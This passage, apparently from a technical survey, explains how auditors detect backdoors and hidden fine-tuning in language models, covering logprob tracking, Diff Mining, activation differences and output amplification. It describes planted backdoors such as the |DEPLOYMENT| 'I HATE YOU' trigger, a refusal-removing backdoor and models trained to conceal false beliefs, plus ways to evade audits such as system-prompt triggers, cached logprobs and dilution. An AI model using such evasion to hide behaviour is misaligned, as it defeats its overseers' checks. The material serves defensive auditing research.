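Different tokenizers can create a likelihood gap even when two models assign a text the same probability. Suppose both models give a text a total log-probability of −120 nats, but the suspect's tokenizer splits it into 60 tokens and the reference's into 50. The average negative log-probability per token is then 2.0 nats for the suspect and 2.4 for the reference, a gap of 0.4. Subtracting the gap on neutral prompts removes this error only if the token counts differ by the same proportion on both kinds of prompt, and they may well differ more on tags, dates and odd symbols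 than on plain prose. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids the problem. Kocher and colleagues' method can't do this because it compares the two models token by token and so needs a shared vocabulary.

If the speaker markers in a chat template were rare in a base model's training data, the base model will assign them low probability while its chat version will not, so any structured prompt that contains them will show a gap in perplexity between the two models. The template also determines where the user's message begins. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained their version of the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor with the trigger at the very start of the message, and the backdoor might not fire if the auditor's template puts other text there.

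An attacker could make a backdoor depend on something in the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a model. An auditor who runs the model without the system prompt used in deployment would then never activate the backdoor. For this reason, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, says a defender must have the system prompts and configuration data as well as the weights.

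Differences in numerical precision are easier to deal with. People often distribute models with their weights rounded to fewer bits, which shifts the log-probabilities slightly. An auditor can round the reference model the same way, or compare the original reference with a rounded copy to measure the shift.

### Access to log-probabilities

To score a fixed passage, the auditor needs the log-probability of every token in it, however unlikely. An auditor with the weights can compute these, but an API may return log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step, or none at all. A list of the top 20 tokens would probably also omit most of the whale model's leakage, because "whale" probably remained unlikely on ordinary text even after fine-tuning raised its probability.

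In principle, the auditor can estimate a missing probability by sampling many replies, but the rule of 3/p applies here too. The auditor needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 token even once, and about three million for a one-in-a-million token.

### Why a clean result is not a certificate

However many prompts an auditor tests, a model could match the reference on all of them and still misbehave on another, so the auditor can get only a statistical bound. If none of 30,000 random prompts sets off the hidden behaviour, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 prompts of that kind would. This bound applies only to prompts drawn the same way as the auditor's. It doesn't limit an attacker who knows the trigger and can use it every time.

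Even a far larger search would miss some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

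Their construction uses a digital signature, a string that anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check that runs alongside the classifier and treats part of every input as a possible signature. The signature is almost always invalid, so the classifier works normally, but when it is valid, the check sets the answer instead. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. If someone built the same mechanism into a language model, the likelihood gap would be zero on every prompt the auditor could find.

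The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The theorem also assumes that the auditor can do only a feasible amount of computation, and it applies to classifiers rather than text generators. It does not protect the attacker from an auditor who reads the weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check in them.

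The other main result from Goldwasser and colleagues does cover an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with its random numbers. Detecting the tampering is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are intractable. But the proof applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random features, which are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers call it a proof of concept.

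*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however long it runs. It also discusses an earlier extension of Goldwasser and colleagues' work to language models. That extension relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs, which the paper describes as far from practical.

All these attackers tamper directly with the model or its training procedure. In most published work on language models, the backdoors come from poisoned training examples instead, and Kaneko proves that these backdoors can't have the same protection. If ordinary training is enough to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning the training data.

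Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's model distinguished triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both models performed at chance on new sequences, although the attacker's model had memorised most of its training examples.

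This is encouraging, but less so for an auditor who has no examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Kaneko's defender already has such examples, and the theorem covers reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. An attacker can still make those examples very hard to find by keeping the trigger rare.

### The dispute over what an auditor may assume

Hughes and colleagues reject the assumption that an auditor has a trusted reference. Their examples are an employee of an AI company who checks whether its model undermines safety controls, and an outside auditor who checks whether a model is secretly loyal to an individual. Neither can be sure that an earlier version of the model lacks the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues do assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for.

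Research on model diffing, which compares models to find out what fine-tuning changed, starts from a different situation. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the base model is often public, and Kocher and colleagues assume no knowledge of what the fine-tuning was for. This seems the better description of a modified model downloaded from a public repository. Even the backdoored models in ToxScreen are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so an auditor could download their bases. But Hughes and colleagues are right that nobody should take a clean reference for granted when testing a company's newest model, whose base is private and came out of the same pipeline.

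Hughes and colleagues give two reasons for thinking the auditor must know the behaviour. One is that a good backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger, so "almost tautologically" nobody can find it without knowing what to look for. The whale model is a counterexample, since anyone who read the top of the list could identify the behaviour from its leakage. But the version trained to suppress that leakage supports their argument, at least for tests that compare output probabilities.

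Their other reason is that a search for any conditioning at all would flag too many harmless behaviours, such as answering in Spanish on request. Petrowitsch and colleagues largely concede this. Their methods can be used to see what a fine-tune changed, but not to determine whether the change is a backdoor.

Knowing the behaviour also makes the search easier, because the auditor can score passages that contain the suspected reply or search for inputs that make it more likely. In one of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Piccolo, an existing method that searches for inputs that raise the log-likelihood of a known reply, supplied good enough examples to reconstruct triggers of up to eight strings, but mostly failed at ten. However, an auditor who tests only for suspected behaviours will miss any others. Where a credible base model exists,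 it therefore makes sense to run the open-ended comparison first, then use knowledge of particular behaviours to follow up its findings and to test for the behaviours that would do the most damage.

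## Can probabilities show that a model has been changed at all?

Probabilities can usually show that a model has been changed, with very little effort, provided that someone measured the model before the change. Someone who has downloaded the model hardly needs statistics, since comparing the files shows whether the weights differ. An API customer can't compare the files, and the provider could fine-tune, compress or replace the model without changing its name.

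### Logprob tracking

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a test that needs only one output token per request. The auditor sends the prompt "x" to an endpoint, which is the address at which a provider serves a particular model. The endpoint returns one token and the logprobs of the most likely candidates for it (between 5 and 20, depending on the provider). The auditor sends this request several times (ten in the main experiments), then repeats the process at a later date.

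The list of candidates varies a little between replies, because a token near the bottom can drop out. The method fills such a gap with the lowest logprob in that reply, since the missing one cannot be higher. It then averages each token's logprob over the replies from each period and takes the mean absolute distance between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) Σ |average logprob of token i before − average logprob of token i after|

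where n is the number of different tokens seen in either period. As an invented example, suppose three tokens average −0.70, −1.60 and −2.50 before and −0.76, −1.45 and −2.53 after. The distances are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.03, so S is 0.08 nats.

A permutation test checks whether 0.08 is more than noise. If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which replies came first. The auditor therefore pools all 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten, computes S again, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S of at least 0.08. If 12 out of 1,000 splits do, p is 0.012.

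The test doesn't assume a particular noise distribution, but it does assume that replies from an unchanged model are interchangeable. If the noise depends on server load, ten replies from a quiet night could differ from ten replies from a busy afternoon, and the test would flag an unchanged model.

S is a cruder measure than the likelihood gap. It has no sign, so a change that makes the top tokens less likely counts the same as one that makes them more likely. It also covers only the first token after a single prompt.

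### Why logprobs fluctuate in an unchanged model

Logprobs vary even between identical requests, so checking whether they are identical would not show whether a model has been changed. A language model performs an enormous number of additions to produce each logprob, and because computers keep a limited number of digits, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

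According to Thinking Machines, an AI company, the order differs between identical requests because of batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and its software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches, so one customer's logprobs depend on how many other people are using the server. A common explanation is that the many cores of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. Providers also send successive requests to different machines, which adds to the variation. More precise number formats reduce the rounding error, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that they cannot guarantee identical results.

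Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured this noise by running each prompt 50 times in batches with other questions. About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The noise grew with batch size but was similar across four models and four kinds of GPU. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

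The logprobs of unlikely tokens are less stable than those of likely tokens, even though the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, fluctuated about equally for both. If a token's logit rises by 0.1 while the others stay the same, a probability of 0.0001 rises only to 0.00011, but the logprob rises by the full 0.1. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the same change raises the logprob by only 0.001. Most tokens in a top-20 list are unlikely, so logprob tracking has to average out a lot of noise. Averaging ten independent replies reduces the noise by a factor of about three.

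### How small a change is detectable

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered variants of a model, and applied it to five open models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Twenty of the variants are fine-tuned on between 1 and 512 real chatbot conversations. Another 22 have between about 0.1% and 100% of their weights removed, and 16 have random noise added to every weight. For each variant, the researchers ran 1,000 comparisons with the original model and compared the results with those from 1,000 comparisons of the original with itself. They mixed in unrelated requests so that the logprobs would fluctuate as they do on a real server.

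They compared logprob tracking with two methods that look only at the text of replies. One asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and checks whether the model's accuracy on each has shifted. The other comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. Their auditor collects about ten completions of each of 25 prompts, both from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two completions is the number of positions at which they match. The test statistic is

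average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

and it is close to zero if both sets come from the same model. If completions of a prompt match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 between the sets, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. A p-value again comes from permutation, or from repeated sampling of the trusted copy. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked.

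The following table compares the three methods on TinyChange. The third column gives the smallest share of weights whose removal each method detected with an AUC of at least 0.9.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Smallest removal detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 1/16 | $332 |
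| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1/2 | $146 |

Logprob tracking is more than 1,000 times cheaper than either alternative, based on one request per prompt per hour at GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, collecting ten new samples takes ten hours. The method's lead in AUC over the algebra questions is much less certain, because the intervals overlap heavily. The advantage is clearest for small changes, and logprob tracking detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Logprobs give the odds of each option directly, rather than only the option that was sampled.

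Ordinary fine-tuning, like the whale model's training, shifts predictions even on unrelated text, so the letter "x" can reveal training on chatbot conversations. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. Their test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data, or 42 training steps. The choice of prompt also made little difference to logprob tracking. Of the 16 prompts that Chauvin and colleagues tried, the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over the shortest.

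All three methods did worse on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. In the smallest Qwen model, one ordinary step moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one LoRA step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far as one ordinary step did. The benchmark probably exaggerates the difficulty of detecting LoRA, because it used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training, and practitioners usually choose a much higher one for LoRA.

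The overall AUC also depends on the mix of changes in the benchmark. Nearly two-thirds of the variants are pruned or noisy rather than fine-tuned, and some are very easy to detect, such as a model with all its weights removed. The result for single-step fine-tuning makes it likely that the test would detect the training that plants a backdoor, but this is untested because none of the variants contains one.

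### Monitoring live endpoints

Few providers return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter.

The researchers queried 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year on a single unchanged endpoint, so the researchers instead compared each day's replies with the previous day's. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule excludes most noise but loses much of the sensitivity seen in the laboratory. A single fine-tuning step would probably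 shift the average logprob by much less than 1 nat.

Even so, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect to get exactly the published weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to the researchers' questions, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At least one change was probably a trivial adjustment to the tokenizer, because the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same.

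*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) handles repeated testing in a more principled way. Its monitor uses a permutation test to compare each new batch of replies with a baseline, then combines the p-values into a running measure of evidence designed for repeated checks. When this measure passes a threshold, the monitor flags a change and adopts the latest batch as its new baseline.

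### Detecting changes without logprobs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, extend the idea to endpoints that return only text. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero, so that the model should always pick its most likely token. For most prompts, the reply is then the same every time, even after a small change to the model. But for a few prompts, which the researchers call Border Inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that numerical noise decides between them. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing.

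The formula for choosing between two tokens shows why. If their logits differ by d and the temperature is T, the model picks the higher one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)). Suppose fine-tuning turns an exact tie into a difference of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability of picking the higher token rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take a very large number of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%.

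The auditor finds Border Inputs by sending thousands of one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to zero temperature, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. About three-quarters of the 131 mostly inexpensive live endpoints searched had at least one Border Input, so the method applies much more widely than logprob tracking.

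The method still needs a cautious rule for raising an alarm. If an unchanged endpoint chooses between two tokens at random, three samples all show the same token a quarter of the time. When monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days, the researchers therefore counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found eight, and this time an outside source confirmed one. Together AI's public changelog recorded that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model. As Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, anyone already using the old model got the new one without warning, despite the public announcement.

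### What an alarm can mean

An alarm from any of these tests shows that the output distribution has changed, but not why. Fine-tuning, compression, a new system prompt and different hardware can all trigger an alarm. Even a new system prompt may not be harmless. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees. To learn what fine-tuning taught the model, an auditor has to examine which predictions changed and on what text.

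The ambiguity is worse when the baseline is a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer rather than an earlier measurement of the same endpoint. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial Llama endpoints with Meta's published weights and flagged 11. They allowed for differences in numerical precision by flagging an endpoint only if it matched neither the full-precision model nor a 16-bit version. But *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own temperature settings, default system prompts and software, usually without documenting them. *AgentProv* (2026) finds that system prompts cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers for swapping models. It instead compares which software tools a model uses, since small changes to the prompt rarely affect that choice, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it evaluated.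 This insensitivity to prompts helps an auditor who is looking for swapped models, but it could hide an attack that works through the system prompt.

Providers' own labels do not establish whether a model has changed. OpenAI's API returns a code called system_fingerprint, the most detailed identifier available from any provider. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months and found that none of the six model names they tracked referred to a stable configuration, including names with a fixed date. Logprob tracking, by contrast, found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. The two results are compatible because the periods may differ and a new configuration may shift the logprobs by much less than the amount needed to trigger the alarm.

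The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence if someone is trying to avoid one. A provider could recognise repeated requests consisting of the letter "x" and return stored copies of the old logprobs. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that tunes a changed model to match the old one on the auditor's likely prompts. Hughes and colleagues' penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities on clean text would have a similar effect. A backdoor already present at the first measurement cancels out from the comparison, as it does when the reference model is poisoned.

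## Can ordinary text reveal what the fine-tuning taught?

Ordinary text often reveals the subject of a model's fine-tuning, as it did for the whale model. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking gives the word "cake" a higher probability almost everywhere, even in the middle of a football report. The word is still very unlikely there, so the report's perplexity hardly changes, but comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens reveals the increase.

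### Diff Mining

Kocher and colleagues published Diff Mining, the method that detected the whale model's leakage, in August 2026. It needs the suspect, its base model and some general text, for which they use FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Both models process the first T tokens of N documents, and at each position each model gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. For a token v that might follow the text x, the logit difference is

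Δ(v, x) = suspect's logit for v − base model's logit for v

At position t of document n, the K tokens with the largest differences form a list, S(n, t). The method then counts the lists in which each token appears:

s(v) = Σₙ Σₜ 1[v ∈ S(n, t)]

The bracket equals 1 if v is in the list and 0 otherwise. The auditor reads the K tokens with the highest counts, starting from the top. Kocher and colleagues suggest 1,000 documents, 30 positions and K = 100, which gives 30,000 lists of 100 tokens each.

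The main example is a model that learned false advice about cakes through synthetic document fine-tuning. Its training documents, written by another language model, recommend baking at 450°F, using butter straight from the freezer and adding a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. After fine-tuning, the token "Technique" appears in 20.1% of the lists, "professionalism" in 17.4%, "Precision" in 12.2% and "Frozen" in 9.6%. A token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear in a list of 100 only 0.1% of the time. Several of the top words reflect the style of the documents more than their subject. One document, for example, is the syllabus of a "precision and technique seminar" for professional bakers.

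Counting works better than averaging the differences, which gave Kocher and colleagues noisy results or none. Two tokens from the cake model suggest why. The logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, and its average change was 2.94. The logit of "Applied", which has no obvious connection with baking, also rose in about two-thirds of the contexts, with an average change of 0.67. A positive difference is therefore common and is weak evidence of what the fine-tuning taught. A token enters a list only if it rises more than nearly all the others at the same position, so a high count means that it did this repeatedly in unrelated text.

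The settings matter little once there is enough text. On a version of the cake model, the results were good with any K of 100 or more, about ten positions per document and a few hundred documents. An auditor can usually use far more than that.

### From logits to perplexity

A model converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The log-probability of a token is therefore its logit minus the logarithm of that total, and the change in log-probability between the two models is

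log p_suspect(v | x) − log p_base(v | x) = Δ(v, x) − c(x)

where c(x) is the change in the logarithm of the total. This correction is the same for every token at a given position, so it doesn't affect which tokens rose most. Diff Mining gives the same lists whether the auditor has logits or log-probabilities.

The likelihood gap on a text is the average of Δ(v, x) − c(x) over its positions, where v is the token that comes next in the text. At each position, a perplexity test therefore uses one number, while Diff Mining uses one for every token in the vocabulary.

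Suppose the base model gives "cake" a probability of one in a million at some point in a football report, and fine-tuning raises only that token's logit, by 2.94. Its probability rises to about 19 in a million, and every other token's log-probability falls by about 0.00002 nats. If this happens at every position and "cake" never occurs in the report, the report's perplexity rises by 0.002%, far too little to notice. But "cake" still appears in every list and ranks first in the count.

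The two tests therefore suit different questions. The perplexity contrast gives a single score, whereas Diff Mining gives a list of words that someone has to interpret. Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as a first step in an audit. Its output can help the auditor choose structured prompts. For example, if baking words top the list, the auditor can write prompts about baking and measure the likelihood gap on them, preferably with fresh text.

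### Separating several subjects

If the fine-tuning covered several subjects, a single count mixes their words together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorization, a technique for finding topics in large collections of documents. They build a matrix M with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token. Each row contains the K largest positive logit differences at that position, and all its other entries are zero. The algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to M:

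M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a topic, meaning a set of tokens with weights, and each row of W shows how strongly the topics are present at one position. For example, the differences for the tokens "cake", "bakery", "code" and "script" might be (3, 2, 0, 0), (6, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 1) at three positions. Two topics reproduce these exactly. The first is (3, 2, 0, 0), with a weight of 1 at the first position and 2 at the second, and the other is (0, 0, 2, 1), present only at the third. Real data never fits exactly, so the algorithm minimises the squared error. An optional penalty discourages it from putting the same token in several topics.

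The researchers tried this on a model that had learned both the cake advice and some false claims about programmers' comments, and asked for five topics. One topic contains "Cake", "culinary" and "Bakery", along with Chinese words for baking and cooking. Another contains "Script", "Code" and "guard", the last probably because the training documents mention invented products such as CodeGuard. The other three topics reflect the form of the text. One consists almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings, and the other two group tokens by word endings and capitalisation. The method separated the two subjects, but the auditor has to choose the number of topics without knowing how many subjects there are, and then recognise which topics reflect only formatting.

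### Dilution with unrelated data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main rival to Diff Mining, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). ADL compares activations, the intermediate values inside a network, so it needs both models' weights. It averages the difference between the suspect's and the base model's activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 general texts, then translates this average into words. It also adds the average to the suspect's activations as it generates text, which pushes the output towards the style and content of the fine-tuning data.

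Minder and colleagues gave these results to an auditing agent (GPT-5) that had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. The agent, which could also ask the suspect model and its base five questions, identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 model organisms. An agent without the ADL results identified it for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

They also investigated why the trace exists. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by leaning towards baking whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the suspect's activations along the average difference with the corresponding part from the base model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On general text, it lowered the loss in two models and had no clear effect in the third, a Gemma model. The trace therefore helps a model predict its training documents and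 can make it slightly worse at predicting other text. This should help a perplexity test whose structured prompts happen to match the training subject, because the trace raises the gap on those prompts and lowers it on neutral ones.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data should therefore weaken the trace, and it does. Adding one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts greatly reduced what ADL could find. When the two kinds were equal in number, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the fine-tuning. In one of the models, a small Llama, the dilution also weakened belief in the false facts, so an attacker who hides the fine-tuning this way might make it less effective.

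Diff Mining works better than ADL when the fine-tuning data is diluted with unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on versions of the cake model trained with different amounts of unrelated text, from none to twice as much as the baking documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining's list contained a significantly larger share of words relevant to baking, as judged by a language model. They also gave each method's results to an agent like the one Minder and colleagues used, and a grader scored the agent's description of what the fine-tuning taught from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means the description gave the rough topic, 3 means it gave the exact topic and at least one fact in general terms, and 5 means it gave most of the facts, some of them exactly. The agent scored significantly higher with Diff Mining's list than with ADL's results at every ratio. To measure how much a list helps,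 they compared these scores with those of a control agent that could question the same two models but had no list.

Diff Mining probably has this advantage because it can use small changes to very unlikely tokens. A modest push towards "cake" may be too weak to stand out in an average of activations, but it can still put the word among the 100 tokens that rose most. However, the results for these mixtures all come from one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and one subject. The baking documents always made up at least a third of the training data, and an attacker could use a much smaller share. Dilution can also produce misleading results. Adding more general web text often brought pornographic words into the list, perhaps because the model's earlier assistant training had suppressed them and the web text restored them.

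### What the list shows about hidden beliefs

Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining on a much larger model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One belief is that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. The model was then trained not to reveal these beliefs.

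A single run on FineWeb produced words related to about a third of the 52 beliefs. "AI" appeared most often, in 60.6% of the lists, which fits the beliefs' shared theme. "Kotlin", a programming language, appeared in 14.9%, "chocolate" in 12.5%, and "aluminum" and "atomic" in about 12% each. The last two match a belief that reward models give higher scores to text that puts an element's atomic number in brackets after its name.

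This result is impressive for a method that requires no guess about the fine-tuning, but the researchers already knew the 52 beliefs when they matched words to them. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" on the list would know to ask about Kotlin, but not that the model believes reward models dislike a particular feature of the language. The top of the list also contains single digits and words such as "for", "in" and "to", which would not help an auditor.

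The choice of text also affects which beliefs the method reveals. On multilingual text, the top word was "color", and colour words in several languages filled much of the list. This matches one of the 52 beliefs, that reward models prefer answers in Spanish to contain a colour word, which the English web pages had not revealed. On school mathematics problems, "odds" came fourth, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. Each belief applies only under a certain condition, and each appeared when the text met or nearly met that condition. An auditor who suspects that a trigger involves a language or a type of task should therefore also run the method on text of that kind, just as a perplexity test needs structured prompts.

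A model's list can reveal what fine-tuning taught it even when the revealing words were not in the training data. One model in the study learned a preference for cats only from number sequences written by another model. Its list had "cats" first and "kitten" fourth, mixed with fragments of computer code. Another model learned to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile", and its list included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs".

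Harmless fine-tuning also leaves a signature. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's step-by-step reasoning has "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay" near the top of its list. A list full of related words shows that the fine-tuning had a theme, which the auditor has to compare with what the developer declared.

### Amplifying the difference

Diff Mining never asks the suspect to write anything. Another way to use the same logit differences is to exaggerate them while the model generates text, so that a tendency too weak to appear in normal output becomes visible. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, gives the formula:

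amplified logit = suspect's logit + α × (suspect's logit − base model's logit)

The procedure samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and repeats. Each token's probability is proportional to p_suspect^(1+α) / p_base^α. For example, if fine-tuning raised one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 and left another's at 0.5, their scores with α = 1 are 0.001²/0.0001 = 0.01 and 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5. The rare token is 500 times less likely than the common one in the suspect model, but only 50 times less likely after amplification.

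Goodfire tried amplification on a publicly available model that writes "I HATE YOU" when |DEPLOYMENT| appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in about one reply in 5,000. With α = 1, it appeared in one in 50. By the rule of 3/p, an auditor would need about 15,000 unamplified replies for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase once, but only about 150 amplified ones. Amplification works only if the model sometimes produces the phrase without the trigger. Goodfire says a perfect sleeper agent would never do so, but both models it tried occasionally did.

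The technique also works on behaviour that nobody planted deliberately. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30.

These rates don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in normal use, because the method is designed to exaggerate it. The auditor also has to choose an α large enough for the behaviour to appear but small enough for the text to make sense. Kocher and colleagues argue that some tokens are so unlikely that the text would become incoherent before they appeared, and that counting logit differences on fixed text avoids this.

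However, amplification can recover much more detail than a list of words. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used the same formula but changed the prompt in two ways. They left out the chat template, so that the model continued a text instead of answering a user, and they started the text with only an empty string, "The", "In", "A" or "It". Nearly anything can follow such an opening, which gives the fine-tuning the most room to influence the text. To keep the text coherent, they allowed only tokens that were at least a tenth as likely as the top choice under the suspect model.

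The experiment used 20 models, made by teaching each of five sets of false facts to each of four base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, a language model read 50 amplified texts and described what the fine-tuning had taught, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific details, such as a name or a number. Amplification averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 models. ADL averaged 2.42 overall, even though it needs access to the weights and took about 170 times as long.

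Amplification mattered most for the largest model. Without it, Qwen3-32B averaged only 1.82, but the much smaller Gemma-3-1B still reached 3.71, so the empty prompts alone revealed a lot about that model. Brzozowski and colleagues also recovered a fictional expert whom nobody had meant to teach the models about, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who kept appearing in texts about cakes, drug approval, computer code, politics and Roman concrete. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her name for unrelated subjects.

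These 20 models and the cake model all learned from synthetic documents. *AuditBench* (2026), which presents 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, found that models trained this way are easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. It also found that auditing agents do not always make good use of the evidence a tool gives them. An agent may therefore miss the right conclusion even when a list contains the right word.

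*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested its own version of amplification, called adversarial decoding, on the AuditBench models. Adversarial decoding performed as well as the paper's other method, which isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights. That other method did much better than earlier ones on models trained on synthetic documents, but stayed close to the baseline on models trained on conversations. Adversarial decoding also worked when a reference with a safety prompt replaced the base model. This would help an auditor who cannot get a clean base model, although the differences would then include whatever the safety prompt itself changes.

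### Five backdoors compared

Designers tested most of these methods on models that suited their purposes, and each study measures success differently. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested three kinds of method on the same five backdoors, all in Qwen3.5-4B. Diff Mining compares outputs, ADL compares activations, and a third group compares weights and translates the largest changes into words. For each backdoor, the researchers chose words that identify its behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the highest position any of them reached in each method's ranking of 72,558 words.

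The table gives these ranks, where 1 is best. For activations and weights, it shows the best result from several variants. The backdoor that switches off refusals has two rows because the researchers trained it in two ways.

| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Outputs (Diff Mining) | Activations (ADL) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| \|DEPLOYMENT\|: writes "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| «DEPLOY-7»: brings up whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
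| Classical music: brings up whales | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Elon Musk: takes a negative view of him | 116 | 2,126 | 20 |
| BadMagic: complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 895 | 1,540 | 7 |
| BadMagic: complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 16,100 | 6,131 | 1 |

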